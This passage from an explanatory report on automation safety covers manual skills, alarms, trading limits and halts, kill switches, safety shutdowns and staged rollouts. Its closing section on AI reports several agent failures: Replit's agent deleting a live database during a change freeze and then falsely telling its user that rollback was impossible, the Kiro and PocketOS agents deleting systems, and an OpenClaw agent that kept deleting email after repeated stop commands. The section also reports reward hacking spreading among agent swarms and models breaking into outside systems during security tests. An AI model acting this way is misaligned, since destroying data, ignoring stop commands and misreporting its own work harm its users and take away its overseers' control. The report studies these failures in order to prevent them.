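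The 747 results suggest that when people run a system manually, they should also do the thinking that the automation normally does. A pilot who holds the controls while a computer shows where to steer gets little practice in navigation. In a plant, an operator could predict how a change in the inflow will affect the tank before looking at the reading. Manual running reduces efficiency somewhat and can cause errors, so it should be limited to quiet periods and to processes where a small mistake does little harm.

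**Simulator drills** let people practise emergencies that would be too dangerous to create. A simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Drills can't cover faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems rather than specific responses. Casner and colleagues found that pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better in the three fault tests. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures. Useful drills would vary the fault and come without warning, and in some the right response would be to leave the automation alone.

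**Fewer and better-ranked alarms** have less experimental support here, but accidents such as Milford Haven are a strong reason to use them. A widely used guideline from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, suggests no more than about ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a plant upset, and top priority for about 5 per cent of alarms. With that 5 per cent share, Milford Haven would have had about 100 top-priority alarms instead of almost 1,800. Engineers have to choose carefully which alarms to remove or rank lower, because an alarm that is useless on most days may be the only sign of a rare fault.

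**Staying involved in part of the task** keeps a person's picture of the situation up to date. Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that borrows Bainbridge's title, cites an early experiment in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic one. It is less clear which part people should keep. The 2014 meta-analysis suggests that they should choose the actions, but *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an experiment with 30 people, found that they recovered worse from failures if they had stopped carrying out the actions, although automating that part helped most when everything worked. A plant could test both arrangements in its own simulator. Neither arrangement is possible for a relay that has to act in a tenth of a second, and both give up some of the speed that people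 install automation to get. Supervisors of AI agents also have to choose between speed and staying involved.

### How lost readiness shows before an emergency

An organisation can measure readiness by running an unannounced drill and timing how long people take to notice the fault, explain it and bring the process under control. The slowest crew's time matters more than the average.

A few successful drills are weak evidence that crews can take over. If crews pass all 20 drills in a year, their true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent. Attendance records are even weaker evidence, as the pilots' training showed. A more informative test is to ask an operator to sketch what the process is doing and predict what it will do next, then compare the answer with the data.

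Planting faults can reveal complacency, but it should be done in a simulator or on a copy of the control screens. Bainbridge warned that making the real automation fail more often would teach operators to distrust it. The organisation can also look for signs of complacency in its routine records, such as alarms that staff silence within a second or two without doing anything else, or handwritten readings that stay the same after a gauge has visibly broken.

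A manager may get the earliest warning from the staff list, by counting how many people on each shift have ever run the process by hand and checking when they last did so. If only two people on the site have done it and both retire next year, the plant may soon have nobody who can take over, even if the automation has never failed.

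## Limits and stops that act before people do

Even a well-trained crew needs time to take over, and some processes do serious damage before anyone notices. Engineers therefore add devices that contain an error before people can respond. The simplest is a hard limit, which blocks any single action above a set size. Other devices pause a process, shut it down, restrict how far a change can spread, or restore an earlier version.

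### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares in a single order covering many shares, called a basket. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty decision by one of Britain's two main financial regulators, the trader typed 58 million into the wrong field. The software treated the number as units of a share index, each worth about $7,700, and created a basket of $444 billion.

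The trader checked the total in a field that would normally have revealed the mistake. But an outside data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected to see.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 without scrolling. The other regulator's *Final Notice* (PRA, 2024) reports that 65 of the warnings came from hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The rest came from soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all with one click. The warning about the basket's total value gave no figure because the market data was missing. A final box showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

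| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader created by mistake | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks on single shares | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Suspended by other controls after selling began | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks stopped 56 per cent of the order, but the rest was still almost 3,400 times the intended sale. Citigroup had set the limit at $2 billion for each stock, 34 times the value of the whole intended basket. It had no hard limit on the basket's total value, although its New York desk had used one since 2013. By 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion, which would have cancelled the entire order.

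The loss was only $48 million largely because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads sales over the day. It sold about $100 million a minute. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes.

The trader noticed a strange position on another screen after about ten minutes, then took more than three minutes to find the order and, after several attempts, cancel it. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about oversized orders but didn't pass them on. It did phone other desks and check the news to find out why the market was falling. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £62 million.

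### When to warn and when to block

A warning relies on someone to reconsider an action they have just decided is right. Reading all 711 warnings at three seconds each would have taken the trader about 36 minutes. A single message that the basket was thousands of times larger than the desk's usual order might have worked better, especially if the trader had to retype the amount to continue. But a tired or hurried person can get past that too, so the firm needs a block, rather than a warning, for any error that would cost more than it can afford.

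Blocks also stop legitimate orders, so a firm that sets its limits very low will have to release orders all day. A firm can warn at one level and block at a higher one, as Citigroup now does for baskets. A wide gap between the levels still lets large errors through. With a $4 billion block, a trader who meant to sell $58 million could click through a warning and sell $3.9 billion. After the incident, Citigroup also cut the limit for a single share from $2 billion to $250 million.

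Someone has to be able to release a blocked order, but it should not be the person who entered it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, which sets rules for firms that trade by algorithm, allows a release only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk managers must verify the release, and a designated person must authorise it. The system should also block an order when the data needed to check it is missing. Citigroup's software let the trader continue even though it couldn't calculate the basket's total.

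A limit on size doesn't catch an error of normal size, such as a payroll batch sent twice, so an employer also needs a limit on the monthly total. FINRA, which regulates US brokers, describes similar gaps in its *Market Access Rule* guidance. Some brokers run separate controls without considering their combined effect, and some leave certain order types out of their checks.

The market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires US brokers to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders with an unreasonable price or size. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires brokers, with limited exceptions, to keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer can't switch them off to trade faster. The EU regulation also limits the number of messages a firm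 can send.

Neither set of rules prevented the best-known failures. The market access rule was in force when Knight Capital's router malfunctioned, and Britain had kept the EU regulation when Citigroup's trader made the mistake. Both let firms choose most of the numerical limits. A 2025 FCA review of ten trading firms found that most understood their obligations but had shortcomings in areas such as testing and deployment, according to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*.

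### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

A trading halt stops trading in a whole market or in one product, regardless of who made the error. The best-known case was on 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes.

At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its software aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When frightened or very fast traders pushed the volume up, the software sold faster. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, calculated that the E-mini fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. By then waiting buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

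At 2:45:28 an automatic system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders, so buyers had a moment to return before the next sale. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause ultimately led to the recovery. It had an interest in saying so, and a single episode can't show what would have happened without the pause. Buyers might have returned anyway once prices looked absurdly low. Still, prices stopped falling almost to the second when the pause ended, which is hard to dismiss as a coincidence. Kirilenko and colleagues, who were not defending an exchange, recommend more short pauses like this one, followed by an auction that lets buyers and sellers return together.

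The pause covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling after it had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their earlier levels. Exchanges later cancelled those trades.

The SEC approved trading halts for single shares that June. These acted only after a price had moved too far, so one mistaken trade could halt a healthy share. In May 2012 it approved a replacement, limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a moving band, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. For most large companies' shares, the band is 5 per cent either side of the average price over the past five minutes, as FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility* explains. If that average is $25, the share can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds,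 the exchange pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

People can't sell during a trading halt, so those who want to may hurry to sell as prices approach the threshold, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute trading halt when a leading share index fell 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day if the fall reached 7 per cent. The market closed early on the first day. Three days later it closed less than half an hour after opening, and most of the fall from 5 to 7 per cent came within a couple of minutes of trading resuming. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening. Chinese shares were already under pressure, so the halts can't explain the whole fall. But they gave investors a good reason to sell quickly, because the two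 thresholds were close together and anyone who hadn't sold before the second was reached had to wait until the next day.

US market-wide halts begin at a 7 per cent fall, and the next threshold is 13 per cent. The first threshold triggered 15-minute halts on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and prices never reached the second. An industry working group concluded in 2021 that these halts had calmed the market without causing harm, although the exchanges were partly judging their own rules. The magnet effect therefore seems to depend heavily on how long a halt lasts and how soon another might follow.

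Halting one product can also disrupt others. On 24 August 2015, the limit up-limit down rules triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 US shares and funds. Traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares weren't trading, and trading in some products paused repeatedly. The exchanges later changed how they reopen trading, and a commentator in Markets Media expected this to reduce repeated pauses.

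FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the US regulators thought a five-second trading pause had worked well in the Flash Crash but might be too short after major news. Buyers can return within seconds if the only problem is missing orders, but they need longer to work out what a bank failure means for a share price.

The EU now requires exchanges to be able to halt or restrict trading in emergencies as well as after large price moves. In 2025, ESMA proposed that exchanges normally compare each price with two reference prices, one fixed for a longer period and one that follows recent trades. The moving reference detects a sudden jump, while the fixed one detects a decline that happens in many small steps.

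### Kill switches

A kill switch cancels a firm's unexecuted orders or cuts its connection to the market without anyone having to find the fault first. The EU regulation requires trading firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, at every exchange they use. Firms must also know which algorithm and trader each order came from, so they can stop one algorithm and leave the rest running.

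There is little evidence that these switches work, because firms have little reason to publish an error that they stopped quickly. Their weakness is clearer, since someone has to decide to press the button. At Citigroup, a perfect kill switch would have stopped the error at most about three minutes sooner, because the trader had to notice it first. Staff may also hesitate, since stopping a healthy system can cost a lot of money and make them look foolish. A firm can reduce this hesitation by deciding beforehand who may press the button and how large a loss requires them to press it.

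The EU regulation also requires a trading system to disable an algorithm automatically after it has repeated its action a set number of times. The algorithm stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. This would suit a fault like Knight's, in which the system repeatedly sent the same kind of order.

Neither version reverses completed trades. If a firm has bought one share and is about to sell a similar one to balance the risk, stopping between the two trades leaves it exposed to that risk. The regulation therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage such positions and to test the plans every year.

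### Safety shutdowns and their arithmetic

In a chemical plant, a safety instrumented system does a similar job without waiting for a person. On the tank, the float switch would have its own small computer and valve, and would shut off the inflow only when the liquid reached, say, 2.3 metres.

Engineers rate such systems by how often they fail when needed. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. The table gives the ratings for systems that have to act less than once a year, and assumes that a dangerous condition arises once in ten years.

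| Level | Failures when needed | Expected time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 years |

If the tank's level rises dangerously once in ten years and the shutdown fails once in 100 demands, the tank should overflow once in 1,000 years (10 × 100). A company with 100 such tanks should expect an overflow every ten years.

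The multiplication holds only if the shutdown shares no fault with the controller. Suppose a tenth of the dangerous rises come from a fault that also disables the shutdown, such as the failure of a sensor that both rely on. The tank would then overflow about once in 92 years. Improving the shutdown to fail once in 1,000 demands would extend that only to 99 years, so the money would be better spent on a separate sensor.

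The rating also depends on testing, because a broken shutdown looks the same as a working one until it is tested or needed. If the shutdown breaks once in 50 years on average and staff test it every year, each fault stays hidden for about six months. The shutdown is then out of action 1 per cent of the time, which gives the failure rate of one in 100. If staff test it only every five years, it will fail about one time in 20 when it is needed, and the tank will overflow about once in 200 years.

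A fuel depot at Buncefield, north of London, shows how both layers can fail. On 11 December 2005 a gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a storage tank. A separate switch should have shut off the flow, but staff didn't know that it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and they hadn't fitted one. About 250,000 litres of petrol overflowed, and the vapour exploded and injured 43 people. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, so the depot was relying on its last layer far too often.

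These systems also succeed, as when safety controllers twice safely shut down the Saudi plant that the Triton malware infected. But successful shutdowns rarely make the news, so public cases are a poor guide to how often these systems fail, and plants' own test records are much better evidence.

### Stops that trip too often

A safety system can also stop a plant when nothing is wrong. Such a false trip wastes production, and restarting a plant is often riskier than running it steadily. Designers can reduce false trips by having several sensors vote. Suppose each sensor falsely detects danger once every five years and misses one real danger in 100, independently of the others.

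| The plant stops if danger is detected by | Real dangers missed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor | 1 in 100 | Once in 5 years |
| Either of two sensors | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 2.5 years |
| Both of two sensors | About 1 in 50 | Very rare |
| Any two of three sensors | About 1 in 3,400 | Very rare |

False trips stay very rare in the last two rows only if staff repair a faulty sensor promptly. Two-out-of-three voting is common in dangerous plants because it causes fewer false trips than a single sensor and is less likely to miss a real danger, although three sensors cost more to buy and maintain.

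People tend to loosen or disable a stop that often trips falsely. A Citigroup control suspended sales of a share once its price had moved 5 per cent from where the order began. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, staff raised the threshold to 15 per cent. That may have been sensible at the time, but nobody reviewed the change for more than two years. During the mistaken sale the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA concluded that it would have suspended more at 5 per cent.

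Operators can be tempted to bypass a stop because they may see a false trip every year and never see the accident that the stop prevents. But if staff bypass the tank's shutdown for 36 days a year, the expected time between overflows drops from 1,000 years to about 92. Staff sometimes need to bypass a shutdown, for instance to test it. The system can make this safer by ending each bypass automatically after a few hours and requiring a second person to renew it.

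### When stopping is dangerous

All these devices depend on the system having a safe state it can reach. A pump can usually stop safely, but an aircraft in flight or a ventilator keeping a patient alive can't.

Designers of such systems make it possible to switch off a faulty function and keep the rest running. Pilots could cut the power to the 737 MAX's stabiliser motor because they could still turn the stabiliser by hand. Airbus's flight computers switch to simpler control modes when their data becomes unreliable. This keeps the aircraft controllable, but removes some automatic protection when the pilots are busiest. On Air France 447, for example, the computers had dropped their protection against stalling.

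A stop that is safe for one machine can harm the system around it. In Spain, power plants disconnected to protect themselves and pushed the grid's voltage higher. The EU regulation addresses this risk by requiring firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. A designer should therefore ask what else depends on a process and how long those dependents can run without it.

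### Staged rollout and automatic return

Many errors begin with a change to the system, and a staged rollout limits how many machines receive the change before anyone knows whether it works. A company might install an update on 1 per cent of its computers, wait a day, then extend it to 10 per cent and finally to all of them. CrowdStrike sent its faulty file to everyone at once. It crashed so many machines that a first stage of a few hundred would probably have revealed the fault within minutes.

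Detecting rarer faults requires a larger first stage. If an update crashes one computer in 1,000, a trial on 100 computers has about a 90 per cent chance of producing no crashes. A trial on 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one. The trial should also include at least one busy period.

A staged rollout can't catch a defect that appears only under conditions that arise after the rollout ends. Microsoft's gateways ran their faulty update for more than three months before it brought down Exchange Online. When an update closes a security hole that attackers are already using, staging also leaves 99 per cent of the machines open to attack during the first stage. A company might then shorten the stages to an hour, but skipping them risks repeating CrowdStrike's mistake.

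Staged rollouts often include automatic rollback, which returns machines to the last working version. Software compares failures on the updated machines with failures on the others. If 2 per cent of requests fail on the new version and 0.1 per cent on the old, the software restores the old version without waiting for an engineer to find the bug. Many phones similarly keep two copies of their operating system and start the old copy if the new one won't start. This protects against faults that would leave a phone unable to download a repair.

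Rollback works only if the old version is sound and still fits its surroundings. Knight's old version was faulty, and restoring it spread the fault to seven more servers. Rollback also fails if the new version has changed a database into a form the old one can't read. Companies can avoid this by first changing the database in a way both versions can handle, then releasing the new program. Rollback also can't recall a payment or an email that the faulty version has sent.

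### Comparing the devices

| Device | Evidence that it works | Main cost | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Strong for errors above the limit | Delays large legitimate actions | Many small errors, or one just below the limit |
| Trading halt | Suggestive for short pauses; mixed for long ones | Traps people who need to trade | Falls in products it doesn't cover |
| Kill switch | Few published cases | Abandons sound work along with faulty work | Everything that happens before someone presses it |
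| Safety instrumented system | Good where plants test it regularly | False trips, testing and extra equipment | Dangers that share a fault with it |
| Staged rollout | Good for faults that appear quickly | Slower updates, including security fixes | Defects that need later conditions |
| Automatic rollback | Good for recent, reversible changes | Loses the new version's improvements | Completed actions and older defects |

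A process can use several limits and stops together, since they fail in different ways, but people also have to test them together. The PRA found that Citigroup had tested its trading systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. The firm could have learned how much of a far too large basket order would reach the market by sending one through a copy of the whole chain of systems with the price feed switched off.

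## What changes when AI is added

A hard limit blocks an oversized order whether a trader, a fixed rule or an AI model chose it. All the earlier questions therefore still apply when AI is added to a process, but some of the answers change. How much they change depends on which job the AI does.

### Three jobs for AI

In the tank example from the first section, a learned model could set the valve's position. Alternatively, it could monitor the readings and alert an operator when something looks wrong, while the old formula keeps controlling the valve. An AI agent could also change the controller's software, such as by rewriting the formula when an engineer asks for a smoother response.

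A model that decides how to move the valve can overflow the tank within minutes, but it can't do anything else. A model that monitors the tank can't cause an overflow on its own, though operators who trust it may stop checking the gauge. An agent that changes the system's software acts rarely, but one bad change affects every later valve movement and may also disable the alarm.

The learned controller at ENEOS Materials makes control decisions. The diagnosis tools at Kuaishou and Meta monitor systems, and engineers make the repairs. NBN Co's agent both finds and repairs faults. A buyer should ask how easily a product can switch between these roles. If an advisory tool has a setting that applies its recommendations automatically, a plant can switch from AI monitoring to AI control without installing anything new.

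### What a fixed rule would not do

The tank's formula always opens the valve to 54 per cent at 2.1 metres. If an engineer instead tells an AI agent to make the overflow alarm go off less often, the agent might open the valve earlier, slow the inflow, or raise the alarm's threshold until it never sounds. All three follow the instruction, but no engineer wrote a rule for any of them, so nobody could have tested them all beforehand. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild real case in which a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs and it bought a dozen on his card for about $31. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four far more serious cases, in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests after discounting evidence that their surroundings were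 real.

The tank's motor can only turn a valve, but a software agent often works with the password or access key of whoever started it, so it can do anything that person can. In 2026 a coding agent at the company PocketOS used an access key issued for managing web addresses. The key also allowed deleting live data, and the agent deleted the company's database and its backups in about nine seconds.

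An intruder who takes over such a tool gets its permissions too. In late October 2026 thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). Futurism reported that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that Binance's own tool was the only new element. The thieves could have carried out the other steps without AI. It's unclear how much they could have stolen without the tool, but a company should list each of its agents among the ways attackers can get in.

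Many sites may also rely on one model. Suppose 1,000 water plants each run different control software, and each plant has a serious failure once in 1,000 days. About one plant fails per day, and repair crews can cope. If all the plants use the same model and the same unusual input defeats it everywhere, they might instead all fail on the same day, once in 1,000 days. The average number of failures is unchanged, but there would be too few crews to repair every plant at once. Wang and colleagues give an example from software, in which an agent made by the company Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

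A second AI that checks the first may not be independent either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. These agents weren't running plants or networks, but a company that counts on agents to catch one another's errors should still expect some of their failures to coincide, as they did in NATS's two identical systems.

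### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a company founder, was building an application with a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his live database. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent later wrote that it had "violated explicit instructions" and destroyed months of work.

Lemkin then asked the agent whether a rollback could restore the data. It replied that this was impossible because it had destroyed every version. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported soon afterwards that the rollback had worked. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

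Any script with the wrong permissions can delete a database. The false report about the rollback is a newer kind of error, and it could have done more harm than the deletion, because anyone who believed it would have stopped trying to recover the data. A faulty sensor can show an operator the wrong tank level, but it doesn't also give wrong advice about cleaning up the spill.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", but this is poor evidence of the cause because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for its actions even when the explanation is false. Investigators therefore need logs from separate software that record each command, when it ran and the permission that allowed it.

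Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating test databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation is probably the most valuable change. As Wang and colleagues point out, an agent weighs a prohibition typed into its instructions against its other instructions. An agent without access to the live database can't delete it, however it weighs those instructions.

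### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon uses and sells. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon Web Services system the previous December. The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter, according to GeekWire. They said engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Several employees said this was the second disruption in recent months to involve AI tools.

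Amazon published a rebuttal the next day and blamed "user error", specifically a role configured with the wrong access. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

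The two accounts are largely compatible. Amazon does not deny in its rebuttal that Kiro chose the deletion, and the newspaper's article had already included Amazon's explanation. The accounts differ on which part to call the cause. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with manual work. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error, but pointed out that an AI agent made it here. Settling the matter would require knowing how often engineers and agents with the same access decide to delete a working environment, and nobody has published those figures.

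Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems, a remedy that makes sense on either account. How much the review helps will depend on how many changes reviewers have to read. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that managers had set a goal of 80 per cent weekly use for the AI tool.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026, when Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week. One lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays press reports that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer run of incidents, and that someone removed the phrase before a meeting. Amazon said the incidents were unrelated and only one involved AI. None involved code written by AI. In the one that involved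 AI, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Even by Amazon's account, a person was in a position to catch the mistake between the AI and the website, and did not. An engineer who opens an old wiki page may easily see that it is out of date, but the same advice can seem current once an AI tool has summarised it. Requiring the tool to show the source and its date would be a simple precaution.

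### Patterns in 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues looked for patterns across many such cases. They searched two public databases of AI incidents by product name, tag and title. Together, the databases held 3,754 records in June 2026. They dropped duplicates, systems that weren't agents, cases without actual harm, and harms that didn't arise between an agent and the people dealing with it. That left 695 incidents, which they sorted into 12 kinds of failure. Two researchers independently coded 139 of them and mostly agreed.

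The study also recorded how much the agent did alone. In 453 low-autonomy incidents, a person took part in each step. In 242 high-autonomy incidents, the agent led while people delegated, approved or observed. The table gives six of the 12 kinds, with percentages calculated from the study's counts. One incident can appear in several rows.

| What went wrong | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
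| The agent went beyond the request | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Nobody noticed the error before it had effects | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| People saw the failure but had no time to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| People tried to stop the agent or hand over, and failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| People could not undo or repair the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| The agent kept using authority given for another purpose | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |

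Agents went beyond the request equally often in both groups, but people lacked time to intervene almost only when agents had high autonomy. This fits the idea that an agent working alone does more before anyone checks its work.

Less often, people try to stop an agent and fail. A director of AI alignment at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent start deleting her email. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it continued until she reached her computer and ended the program. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails. The agent had received her stop commands as more text to interpret. A real kill switch cuts off an agent's access whether or not the agent cooperates.

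The researchers warn that they counted only publicly recorded failures, so the table can't show how often agents fail in use. High-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so part of the contrast may be between older and newer products. Many low-autonomy cases involve chatbots that gave false information, which has little to do with running a plant or a network.

The search also missed cases. The researchers checked 280 random records it had not selected and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, about 230 of the 2,775 unselected records belonged, so the study covers roughly three-quarters of the relevant incidents in the two databases. All 23 fit the existing categories. Another weakness is that incident databases repeat press reports. For example, the study includes the Financial Times' version of the Kiro outage and describes it as at least the second such disruption, which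 Amazon disputes.

Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how a company deploys an agent as well as on the model. The deletions at Replit and PocketOS support this, since tighter permissions would have prevented both. But the study's databases don't record whether a checkpoint existed or how many actions the agent took after the last human input, so the study can't measure how much better one set-up is than another.

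### The outages of November 2026

Nine organisations had widely reported outages between 12 and 17 November 2026, including Microsoft's email failure and the FAA's overloaded network. US officials ruled out a coordinated attack. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outages to companies patching security flaws "on much larger scale" than before, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026). *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report that bank executives and the NSA gave Congress a similar explanation. On this account, AI tools had found so many flaws that organisations were installing more fixes at once than their systems could handle.

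The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that researchers had disclosed 100,000 software flaws during the year, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic (November 2026). Microsoft fixed over 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month a year earlier.

More patches mean more outages even if each patch is as safe as before. Suppose an organisation installs 20 patches a month, and one in 1,000 breaks something important. It has a serious breakage about once every four years. If the number of patches rises to 400 a month, it has one about every two and a half months. If hurried testing also doubles the risk of each patch, it has one about every five weeks.

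Installing fewer patches would reduce these breakages, and attackers were known to have used only 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws, or 1.4 per cent. In a month with 400 patches, that would be five or six. But nobody can tell in advance which flaws attackers will use, and a published patch can show them where the flaw is.

The arithmetic makes the officials' account plausible, but it doesn't establish what happened in any particular outage. Hochstein went through the public reporting on all nine and found explicit mention of vulnerability patching for only one, the NSA's. A patch for flaws in the programming language PHP had slowed the agency's classified network. The other eight look like this:

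| Organisation | Reported cause | Does it fit the patching account? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | An internal update | Possibly; the update's purpose is unknown |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in its own hardware systems | Possibly; what triggered the bug is unknown |
| Microsoft | A defect in an update from July | Poorly; the update was months old |
| FAA | New network equipment | Poorly |
| Workday | Its disaster recovery site wrote to live databases | Poorly |
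| United, Marriott, Anthropic | No details | Unknown |

Clayton also told Congress that the outages were separate failures "associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026). That broader claim fits most of the known causes, since replacing a router is a technical change, but it has much less to do with AI. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything.

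The outages may seem clustered partly because reporters were paying more attention. After two national failures in two days, they had good reason to cover trouble with a hotel chain's sign-in page that they might otherwise have ignored. Without a count of similar outages in ordinary weeks, it's hard to tell how unusual these six days were.

Even if the patching account is right, AI found the flaws and organisations chose how fast to install the fixes, although Tangermann blames AI in the headline. Arun Sundararajan, another New York University professor, told ABC News that there is a much better detection system but no equally fast correction system. Companies could try using AI to test patches as well as to find flaws, but they would still need time to install the patches in stages.

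### Where AI has measured advantages

Driverless cars provide some of the best evidence on AI that makes decisions within a process, because both the crashes and the miles are known. Waymo, the largest US operator, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, but moderate errors in the comparison wouldn't reverse a difference this large.

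The miles driven so far are too few to establish much about deaths. US roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have about three deaths over the same distance. That estimate is rough because city streets differ from the average road.

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

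The crash record and the freeway ban both matter in judging these cars. Cars that share software can all make the same mistake, whereas one person's misreading of a road closure doesn't cause other drivers to misread it. A single correction can also improve the whole fleet, and the company can suspend freeway driving while its cars keep working in the city.

Cooling systems are closer to the tank example. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), the AI company DeepMind described a model that adjusted the cooling in Google's data centres. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors and chose the settings it predicted would use the least energy within safety limits. The data centre's ordinary control system then checked those settings against limits the operators had chosen. Operators could return to the old rules at any time.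 DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues tested a learned controller in two other buildings and found savings of about 9 and 13 per cent over the existing controls.

The best evidence here for AI that monitors other systems is still the faster fault diagnosis at Kuaishou and Meta. But both companies measured their own tools, and engineers may have used the tools more on the kinds of incident they handle well.

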